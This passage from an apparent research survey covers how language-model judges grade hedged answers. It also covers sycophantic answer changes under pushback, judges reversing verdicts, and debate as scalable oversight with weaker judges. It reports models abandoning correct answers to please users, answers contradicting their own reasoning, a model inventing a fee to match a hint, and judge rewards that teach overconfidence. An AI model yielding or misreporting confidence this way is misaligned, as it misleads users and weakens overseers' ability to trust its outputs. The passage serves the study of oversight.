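Hedging failures are a promising target for weaker judges, because a judge can compare an answer's wording with the model's behaviour without knowing whether the answer is true. This comparison can work even when the judge and the answering model share a false belief, a case in which methods based on disagreement all fail. But judges also react to hedges when they are supposed to be grading correctness, and this has often led weaker judges to grade badly.

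### Measuring the wording and the behaviour

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, split an answer into assertions and give each one two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the assertion after reading only the answer. Agreement comes from asking the model the same question 20 more times, and is the share of the new answers that don't contradict the assertion. The answer's faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers over its n assertions:

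faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − agreement|

Suppose a model writes that a bridge is in Porto and opened in 1886. None of the 20 new answers names another city, but 12 give a different year, so agreement is 1.0 for the city and 0.4 for the year.

| Wording | Decisiveness (city, year) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| "It is in Porto. It opened in 1886." | 1.0, 1.0 | 1 − (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70 |
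| "It is in Porto. It may have opened in 1886." | 1.0, 0.4 | 1 − (0 + 0)/2 = 1.00 |
| "I think it is in Porto. It may have opened in 1886." | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 − (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.80 |

The measure penalizes both missing and needless hedges, and the true opening date doesn't enter into it.

A model that gives consistent answers would get a high average faithfulness score just by never hedging. To prevent this, the metric averages faithfulness within each of ten bands of agreement, then across the bands. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals the agreement there, and the bands are evenly spaced from 0 to 1.

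Five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. They hedged only when the prompt asked them to. When it did, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra. But a model that gave every answer a decisiveness of 0.5 would miss by 0.25 on average and score 0.75 without tracking its uncertainty. The correlation between decisiveness and agreement is more informative, and Yona, Aharoni and Geva found that it was weak.

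*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. Average scores were 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions to hedge and 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple instruction for each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average agreement was below 0.25. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts that describe the model being tested as good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedges. On questions about obscure facts, these prompts raised four models' scores from 0.51–0.60 to 0.63–0.75. Human raters preferred the new answers in 83% of comparisons, but uniform hedging could also have produced scores this high.

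In both studies, the judge was about as strong as the best models it scored, so neither study shows what a weaker judge can do.

### What a weaker judge can read off the page

Rating the wording takes little ability, though the prompt matters. On one test in the *MetaFaith* study, ratings by Gemini 2.0 Flash correlated at 0.67 with human ratings, compared with only 0.21 for the 2024 scoring set-up. Finding the hedges is easier still. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to pick out hedges in the answers of 13 models, including the far stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 300 samples that Liu and Cohan checked by hand, Flash-Lite found every hedge, and 97% of the phrases it marked were hedges.

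The behaviour is harder to measure because the judge needs repeated samples. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), whose method adjusts the wording of finished answers, reports that sampling gave the most robust uncertainty signal but required significant computation. The judge must also recognise when two samples contradict each other. This is easy when the answers are dates, but deciding whether two long proofs conflict may take as much ability as checking them.

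A judge that learned what each hedge means when a particular model uses it could rely on the wording and use fewer samples. For example, "perhaps" might go with an agreement of 0.8 in one model and 0.5 in another. Liu and Cohan tested this approach by averaging, for each model and task, the agreement of all sentences containing a given hedge, then using the average to predict agreement in new sentences. The predictions were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same task and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other tasks. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 on the same task to 0.26 on others.

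Agreement also differed little from one hedge to another. Most models ranked the hedges fairly consistently across tasks, but largely because the researchers included "no hedge" in the ranking. Without it, Qwen3-32B's average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A judge can therefore learn something about how sure a model is from whether it hedges, but much less from which hedge it uses.

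### A penalty for hedging

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, found that some judges marked down hedged answers even when they had the correct answer to compare against. Models hedge wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, which gives a judge some reason to mark down hedging only when it doesn't know the correct answer.

The EMBER benchmark has two parts. The first has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. GPT-4o inserted phrases of doubt or certainty that language models often use, and human annotators corrected the results. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to grade. In the second part, the judge chose between a right and a wrong response to each of 823 instructions, without a reference.

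| Judge | Correct GPT-4 answers accepted: plain | Same answers, hedged | Right response chosen: both plain | Only the right response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

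Llama-3-8B, a much weaker model than GPT-4, rejected about half of GPT-4's correct answers when they contained a hedge. It was stricter with hedged wrong answers too, accepting 13% of GPT-4's instead of 53%. Among judges that had a reference, stronger models weren't reliably less affected by hedging, since GPT-4o lost 19 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo lost five. When judges compared pairs of answers, the two strongest lost the least. When the correct answer in a pair was hedged, all five judges chose the wrong one less often if it expressed emphatic confidence, with a phrase such as "very confidently", than if it was plain.

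The best-known result comes from a third test, in which Llama-3-70B chose between responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It preferred GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Because the judge was weaker than GPT-4o, this is the closest any of these experiments came to a weaker judge assessing a stronger model that hedges. But the added hedges didn't reflect GPT-4o's own doubt, and none of the experiments had a weaker judge grade answers in which a stronger model had chosen where to hedge.

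Human graders assessed 100 of the factual answers and were right 87.3% of the time on the plain versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. They did not take part in the pairwise tests, where they might also have preferred the plainer response.

### What remained after a repair

Some of EMBER's hedges are strong enough to change what an answer seems to claim. One answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names a character, and a judge could reasonably read it as declining to answer. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) found that the wording of inserted hedges can create most of an apparent penalty for hedging.

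The PolyJudge-Uncertain benchmark contains 320 factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has an assertive and a hedged version, which makes 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and could see a reference answer. The answers came from templates, so there was no answering model to compare the judge with.

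In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 19 of 20 correct assertive answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). The researchers read the errors and found that some templates, especially the Hindi ones, were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and ran the full benchmark, the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones.

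A preference for assertive wording remained when the judge compared two answers:

| Pair | Assertive answer preferred | Hedged answer preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged right, assertive wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were right, the judge could have declared a tie but almost never did. Instead, it favored the more assertive answer. It almost never chose a wrong answer over a right one because the wrong one was more assertive.

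This may explain part of the shift from GPT-4o to GPT-3.5 Turbo in EMBER, where both responses could be right. It can't explain the 823 pairs in which only one response was right and the hedge made judges choose the wrong one. The difference is probably that GPT-4o-mini had a reference answer to check against, while EMBER's judges had to work out for themselves which response in a pair was right, and wording sways judges more when they are less sure. A weaker judge grading a stronger model on hard questions is in the same position as EMBER's judges, usually with less ability to find the answer.

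Newer judges seem harder to sway with confident wording. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite 500 pairs of answers to questions about common misconceptions so that the wrong answer sounded certain and the right one doubtful. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, Gemma 4 26B in 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b in 92.4%. These judges would probably have got some of the original pairs wrong too, so the wording may explain only part of their errors. Invented citations had a much larger effect, lowering Gemma's accuracy to 51.0%. The judges were not clearly weaker than the model that wrote the text, so the test doesn't show how well a much weaker judge would do.

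The judge's instructions also affect how much assertive wording changes its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested several judges after making one of two answers more assertive. The change shifted the probability of the outcome by 0.08 to 0.14 under a prompt with a scoring rubric, but by at most 0.02 under the most resistant prompt. If a rubric rewards fluency or authority, an answer can earn points for its assertive wording.

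Weaker judges were generally easier to sway with other irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that swapping two answers reversed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, but only 12% to 15% of the much stronger MiniMax models' verdicts.

### Judges' confidence in their own verdicts

An operator could tolerate a judge that misreads some hedges if the judge were unsure in those cases, because a person could then review them. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the judges that most need review are the least likely to report being unsure. They gave 14 models the 350 response pairs in JudgeBench, each with one correct response and one that is subtly wrong, and asked the models to choose a response and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

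| Judge | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 57 points |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 74 points |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so lack of ability alone can't explain scores below 50%. Either something about the wrong responses led weak judges to choose them, or the scoring counted something besides a wrong choice as an error. This makes the calibration figures for those judges hard to apply to other tasks, but the trend also holds among the models that scored 50% or higher.

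Other ways of measuring confidence didn't help much. GPT-4o's calibration error was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 with agreement across ten runs, and 45 with token probabilities. The judge repeated the same wrong verdicts, as answering models do with confident errors. All 14 judges read the same responses, so the capability gap between the judge and the model that wrote the responses varied, but the study doesn't relate calibration to that model's strength.

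As a remedy, Tian and colleagues had one model read several judges' verdicts and explanations and make the final choice. In this role, Mistral-Nemo's accuracy rose from 20% to 67% and its calibration error fell from 74 to 20 points. But a majority vote of the judges was right 80% of the time, so the weak model lost information that counting votes would have kept. Qwen3-235B, in the same role, was right 86% of the time.

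Good calibration on ordinary answers doesn't protect a judge from misleading wording either. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The answers were written by GPT-4 Turbo, a much older model than the judges.

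### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, and a judge that prefers confident wording then teaches overconfidence. Suppose a model has probability p of being right. Adding a hedge costs it c in reward if the answer is right and gains it b if the answer is wrong. On average, the hedge pays when

(1 − p) × b > p × c, that is, when p < b / (b + c)

If a judge rewards hedging on a wrong answer as much as it penalizes hedging on a right one, a model maximizes its expected score by hedging whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If the judge gives no credit for hedging on a wrong answer, hedging never raises the model's expected score, however unsure the model is.

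When Llama-3-8B judged GPT-4's answers, a hedge lowered the chance of acceptance by 47 percentage points if the answer was right and by 40 if it was wrong. A model trained to win this judge's approval would gain by dropping every hedge. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, GPT-4o-mini also preferred the assertive version of right answers and, when it chose at all, usually preferred the assertive version of wrong ones. Even a tie-breaking preference that seems harmless in an evaluation could matter in training, because it would apply to every pair of equally good answers.

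*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters create the same incentive, because they often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one. The paper does not test this experimentally, and the *MetaFaith* results give it little support. *MetaFaith* scored an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model after each of three successive training stages. Without instructions to hedge, the model's faithfulness was 0.40, 0.40 and 0.38. It already hedged too little to be faithful after the first stage, which used example answers rather than preferences. None of the studies of judges trained a model on the verdicts of a judge that penalizes hedging, so the size of the effect is unknown.

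Developers can change the incentive by penalizing confident errors. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and 99% for λ = 100. At λ = 0, the model should always answer. But whoever applies this reward must know which answers are wrong, and a weaker judge often can't tell.

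Rewarding faithful wording avoids that problem. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sample a model's answers, add hedges that match how well the samples agree, and fine-tune the model on the result. This method needs no answer key. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, reward a model when the confidence score it gives each sentence matches the agreement among its samples. The model also predicts how closely the two will match, and training reinforces its more faithful answers more strongly when that prediction is accurate. This improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. A second model then turns the confidence scores into hedges. The full reward also includes correctness, to keep the model from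 becoming less accurate, so this version needs an answer key.

A weaker judge could supply the faithfulness part of such a reward on short factual answers, where it only has to rate wording and compare samples. The training would still not correct confident errors. If a model gave the same false answer every time, the training would even reward it for stating that answer without a hedge.

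## Telling a warranted change of answer from an unwarranted one

To judge whether a change of answer is warranted, a model has to look at what led to the change, whereas it can rate an answer's wording from the answer alone. Some ways of checking what led to the change require no knowledge of the subject, but others require nearly as much as answering the question, and a weaker judge is likely to fail at those.

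### Two kinds of change

Ma and colleagues, who gave the earlier examples of the musician and the violin concerto, call the two kinds of change unsupported yielding and rational updating. They measure each on its own set of questions. A model first answers every question undisturbed. Where it was right, a user pushes back without giving evidence. Where it was wrong, it receives a reference note. The two rates are

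unsupported yielding = right answers dropped under pushback / answers that were right at first

rational updating = wrong answers corrected on evidence / answers that were wrong at first

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and its developer then trains it to resist pushback:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped under pushback | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 60 (10%) |
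| Wrong answers corrected on evidence | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Answers changed in total | 36 | 14 |
| Right answers at the end | 72 | 62 |

The training halved how often the model gave in without good reason, but the model ends up with ten fewer right answers. A developer who counted only changes of answer would still call the training a success.

Ma and colleagues found losses of this kind in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For three of the models, training to resist pushback lowered at least one measure of updating on three of the four datasets. The fourth model, which yielded least to begin with, didn't become more resistant. The worst case was Llama-3.1-8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 33 percentage points and updating by 54. Training for both goals at once helped, but each model still failed to improve on both goals on at least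 one dataset.

Suppressing one behaviour may damage the other because the neurons and attention heads behind the two overlap substantially, as Ma and colleagues found. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) provides evidence for a simpler explanation, that both behaviours depend mainly on the answer the user names. It separates what a user does (asks again, agrees, objects) from any answer the user names. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 trivia errors that it didn't correct when asked once more. Further asking fixed two of them and a fresh chat fixed none, but naming the correct answer, with no evidence for it, fixed 75% to 95%. A retrieved sentence fixed 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the correct answer and at most 12% if it didn't.

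The pushback that Ma and colleagues tested also named an answer, which was wrong. If a model mostly adopts whichever answer the last message contained, it will look sycophantic when that answer is wrong and rational when it is right. Training that weakens this tendency would then make the model less likely to switch to the suggested answer in either case.

### Replaying the conversation without the pushback

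The least demanding check requires no judgement of content. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, took transcripts containing a question, a model's answer and one line of pushback, and had the model answer again. They then replayed each transcript with the pushback deleted and everything else unchanged. Their protocol, SycoLens, measures the effect of a line as

effect = share of replays that change the answer with the line − share that change it without the line

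If a model changes its answer in 14 of 20 replays with the user's pushback and in 5 of 20 without it, the pushback accounts for 45 of the 70 percentage points. The other 25 are unrelated to the user and should be subtracted. This correction can be large. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time with no pushback.

Huang and Zhang ran 762,018 replays on eleven frontier models. On 240 short moral stories, they compared lines that stated the opposite opinion with lines that only disputed the answer. Model rankings were similar across lines of the same kind (average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88) but almost unrelated between the two kinds (−0.01). GPT-5-mini moved 5 points after a mild objection and 38 after an opposing opinion, while Haiku 4.5 moved 22 and 13. Which model looks more sycophantic depends on the kind of line the tester uses.

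A single flip rate also hides what a model does before it changes its answer. On arithmetic, where the right answer is known, two Claude models reacted very differently to a user who stated the opposite answer fairly confidently:

| Percentage points | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect from replies that recompute | 29.7 | 12.3 |
| Effect from replies that don't | 2.2 | 51.3 |
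| Wrong answers dropped more often than right ones by | 51.1 | −16.5 |

Sonnet 4.6 mostly reworked the problem and corrected itself. Haiku 4.5 mostly gave in, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. A judge that couldn't do the arithmetic could still have distinguished these behaviors by checking whether the reply showed working. Huang and Zhang counted a reply as recomputing if it wrote out at least three intermediate values. In one reply that failed this test, Haiku 4.5 said it was recalculating, but showed no working and gave a new wrong value. This cue would stop being useful if a model learned to write working for show.

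Replays show that the pushback caused a change, but not that the change was wrong, because pushback also caused Sonnet 4.6's corrections. They also require rerunning the answering model, which may be impossible if it is an agent that has already acted.

Whether a judge could skip the replays and flag every change that follows pushback depends on the model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, pushed back on trivia answers from eight open models. In the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, pushback turned right answers wrong 5.0 times as often as it turned wrong answers right. In the 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, the ratio was 0.7. With a stronger model, a larger share of the judge's flags would therefore fall on corrections.

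The ratio may be worse under heavier pressure. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, had six older models judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, then insisted on the opposite verdict. The models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. (Their accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, less than those two figures imply.)

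### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

Reading the reasoning is somewhat harder for a judge, but the judge still doesn't need to know the right answer. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found that a model's chain of thought can stay right while its answer becomes wrong. In one case, a user asked "Are you sure?" after Qwen3-32B answered a question about tonsillar tissue. The model's reasoning returned to the correct option, C, but it then answered D.

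Each model went through eight rounds of pushback, and the percentages here cover the first time a right answer turned wrong. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning still reached the right answer in 51% of 67 such cases on general-knowledge questions and in 50% of 40 cases on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. With the model's separate reasoning mode switched off, the shares fell to 13% and 15%. They were 19% and 22% in Gemma-4-31B, which wrote its reasoning as part of the answer. On school mathematics, where the last step of the reasoning is the answer, Qwen3-32B's share was 32%, though from only 25 cases.

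This is a favourable case for a weaker judge. It only has to notice that the reasoning ends in C and the answer is D, which doesn't require knowing where tonsillar tissue is found. Li and colleagues' judge read the reasoning without seeing the question or the correct answer, and named the option the reasoning settled on. The judge was Qwen3-32B itself, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker model could do the same, but the task is reading comprehension, much like picking out hedged wording.

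A judge can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the answer or the reasoning is right. When Li and colleagues had the model rewrite its answer to match its reasoning, the rewrite did harm in 56% of the general-knowledge cases where they applied it and fixed an error in 13%. They attribute the harm to the reasoning, which also mentions the user's wrong option when the model is under pressure. But a rewrite can only do harm where the answer would otherwise have been right, so the judge may also have flagged many right answers. A mismatch is a good reason to review an answer, but not to replace it automatically.

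*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) had more success by pointing out the contradiction and letting the model recheck. The auditor, GPT-4o, wasn't given the correct answers and checked only whether the steps supported the conclusion. The test used 500 school mathematics problems, each with a confident wrong hint. On one of them, Llama 3.3 70B calculated 45, answered 50 to agree with the hint, and returned to 45 after the audit. Its overall accuracy was 96.2% without hints, 90.2% with them and 96.6% after the audit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about two points more accurate than the auditor on the problems without hints, went from 95.4% to 98.0%.

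Those gains came from bluntly worded audits. After politely worded ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell slightly, to 94.4%. In one case, Claude had answered correctly, but the auditor remarked that the hint might point to a missing setup fee, and Claude invented a fee to reach the hinted number. A judge's comments can therefore cause an unwarranted change of answer.

In some models, mismatches between the reasoning and the answer are rare. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) asserted wrong answers to five models that reason about images, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The rates at which the reasoning and the answer gave way differed by only 1.4 points on average, and by 0.8 points when the pushback came in a second turn. The contrast with Qwen3-32B may be partly due to definitions, because Islam and colleagues counted the reasoning as giving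 way once it conceded ground to the user's claim, whereas Li and colleagues looked only at where it ended. Even so, a judge that checked only for mismatches would probably miss most of these models' unwarranted revisions.

### When the reasoning changes with the answer

If the new answer follows from new reasoning, the judge has to decide whether that reasoning is sound. This is easiest when the user has supplied a document, because the judge can check whether it supports the new answer. Tran suggests a crude version of this check, looking only at whether the passage contains the answer at all. This matters because retrieved sentences without the correct answer made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. But a filter without access to the correct answer repaired few errors, and a passage can contain an answer and still be wrong.

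An argument is harder to assess than a document. To test how much the answer depends on the reasoning, Islam and colleagues took cases in which a model had given in, restored the correct reasoning it had written before the pushback, and let it answer again with the pushback still in place. Models returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of cases on competition mathematics, compared with 31.4% on yes-or-no questions about pathology images. In mathematics, then, the mistake usually lies in the reasoning that changed. A judge with both versions could concentrate on the steps that differ instead of checking the whole solution, but it would still need to be able to judge those steps. Finding them may also be hard, because the judges in the study agreed less well with human annotators on where the reasoning first gave way than on whether it did.

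Chang and Geng found a limit of consistency checks on questions about cause and effect. In 51 cases, no audit led any of the models to the right answer. The reasoning was orderly and supported the wrong conclusion, so there was no contradiction to find.

A judge can't treat a model's sticking to its answer as a sign that the answer is right, either. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 transcripts in which its earlier answer was wrong. Disputing the answer was 29 to 41 points less effective at getting the model to abandon it when the transcript included a full derivation with one faulty step than when it gave only the wrong value.

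### Who did the classifying

Ma and colleagues sorted changes by comparing both answers with the known correct one. The other studies had to interpret free text, and some checked their method for doing so more carefully than others. Two of the checks used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | What classified the changes | Check on the classification |
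|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhang | A program reading a fixed last line | No judge model involved |
| Tran | String matching | Preferred because a judge model missed its preset validation bar |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, shown only the reasoning | On 100 mismatches, GPT-4o named the same option in 86, none in 13 and another in 1 |
| Islam and colleagues | GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Gemini 3 Flash breaking ties | Three authors labelled 200 items; kappa 0.83 to 0.93 |
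| Aamir and Bin Adil | Claude Haiku 4.5 | One author labelled 200 items; 81% agreement, kappa 0.71 |
| Chang and Geng | GPT-4o, then GPT-5.2 on the same responses | The two judges put three of five models in different categories |

None of these studies directly tested whether a clearly weaker judge can classify a stronger model's revisions without seeing the correct answer. GPT-5.4-Mini helped judge Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 8 points more accurate on the questions, but the judges could see the correct answers. Haiku 4.5 was far stronger than the two small models whose replies the author checked, yet it marked as incorrect 14 of the 92 replies that the author judged correct.

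Chang and Geng's comparison of two judges comes closest to testing whether a weaker model can tell warranted changes of answer from unwarranted ones. Five models answered questions about cause and effect and then received criticism. According to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped 17.1% of its right answers, and the criticism fixed 30 more answers than it spoiled. According to GPT-5.2, which judged the same responses, Claude dropped 33.3%, and the criticism spoiled 11 more than it fixed. If GPT-5.2 was right, as Chang and Geng assume because it is the stronger model, GPT-4o missed about half of the unwarranted revisions. But GPT-4o was also more accurate than Claude on these questions (52% against 33%), so it was not judging a model stronger than itself.

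### Judges that reverse their own verdicts

A judge comes under the same pressure if someone can dispute its verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, had nine frontier models give verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or AI-written, and then pushed back for up to ten turns. GPT-5 extracted the verdicts from the replies. The judges reversed 25% to 71% of their verdicts under scripted pushback and 62% to 91% when another model adapted its arguments to theirs. These ranges match the averages for individual tasks, not for judges. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the prompt, reversed only 2% to 9% of verdicts.

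Where correct labels existed, most reversals moved away from them (56% to 63% under scripted pushback and 70% under adaptive pushback). The items were deliberately chosen to be borderline. On an ordinary sample from one safety dataset, the reversal rate was 5 to 13 percentage points lower under scripted pushback but about the same under adaptive pushback.

Smaller judges weren't necessarily easier to sway. Averaged over tasks and types of pushback, Gemini 3 Flash kept 80% of its verdicts, about as many as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro (79%) and far more than GPT-5 (42%).

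A judge that repeats its verdict when asked again may still reverse it when challenged. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of chatbot responses. The judges were highly stable when asked neutrally to reconsider, but they reversed 49% of their verdicts when a user argued for the other response. Dutta and Moharir class 64% of these reversals as harmful, and the judges had reported high confidence even in verdicts that were easy to overturn. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that other judges reversed 13.6% of their pairwise verdicts when given the identical comparison again without any pressure, so tests of how judges respond to pushback also need a control without it.

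In the Meta study, how consistently judges repeated their verdict on an item when asked again helped predict how often that verdict changed under pushback, with an average absolute correlation of 0.42. Agreement among the nine judges before any pushback was a better predictor, at 0.59, and verdicts changed less often on items with a larger initial majority. An operator could also keep the first verdict and not let the answering model reply. That would lose the 37% to 44% of reversals under scripted pushback that were corrections, and it would rule out debate, in which models argue in front of the judge.

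## Weak judges who hear a debate

A judge that faces pushback from one model hears only one side. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a less capable judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. The judge may be unable to find a mistake in a long solution but able to confirm it once the opposing model points it out. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

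Debate is one of several methods of scalable oversight. Another is iterated amplification, in which an overseer answers a hard question by combining the answers to easier ones. Researchers want to use these methods on questions whose answers nobody can check, but they have to test them on questions with known answers and hide those answers from the judge.

### One wrong answer, judged in three ways

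Suppose a strong model writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program starts with a "largest so far" of 0, goes through the list, and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger number. It wrongly returns 0 for a list of only negative numbers. A weaker model has to decide whether to accept the program.

In answer-only judging, the judge sees just the task and the program. It tries the list 4, 9, 2, gets 9, and accepts.

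In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for the answer, and the judge can ask it questions. The judge asks what happens if the largest number appears twice. The consultant correctly replies that this makes no difference, and the judge accepts the program with more confidence than before.

In debate, a second model argues against the program and suggests testing it on the list −3, −7. The judge traces the program on that list, gets 0, and rejects the program. The judge didn't have to think of negative numbers itself, but it did have to try the example. If it had only weighed the two models' arguments, it might have sided with the program's author.

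Some experiments assign the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how a developer would use a consultant.

### Early results with weak model judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine tasks made up of two-option questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all long out of date. On three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions with images, the judge had the same information as the debaters and differed only in ability.

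Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy was an easy rival, since the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether debate beats a judge that simply picks an answer unaided:

| Judge | Debate against answering unaided, article hidden | Debate against answering unaided, text questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
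| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most when it gave the judge missing facts, but letting the judge read the article worked better. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate helped only one of the three weaker ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments.

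They also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest judge, chose the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't take this into account.

When the consultant chose its own side, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debates where one model chose its side and the other had to oppose it, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones.

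### Proposer and critic on code and puzzles

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) designed a test closer to practice in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model, the proposer, writes its own answer to a problem. Another copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and decides whether to agree or disagree, so neither has to defend a position it thinks is false. Both then give two rounds of speeches. A weaker model reads the problem, the answer and the speeches, and judges whether the answer is right or wrong.

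The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, which hidden tests grade, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The judge's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Proposer and critic / judge | Problems each solves alone | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's first statement | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
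| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74 / 65 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 88.7 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 63 / 13 | 75.8 | 80.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 61 / 29 | 63.0 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68 / 59 | 83.3 | 81.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65 / 52 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 77.6 |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved about one puzzle in eight by itself, but with a critic's help it judged more than nine answers in ten correctly. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement.

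Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong answers and averages the two, because a judge can have high accuracy just by accepting every answer. If 75 of 100 answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has 75% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43. Judges' macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy for the first three pairs, and not significantly different for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

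### Wrong answers with a good defence

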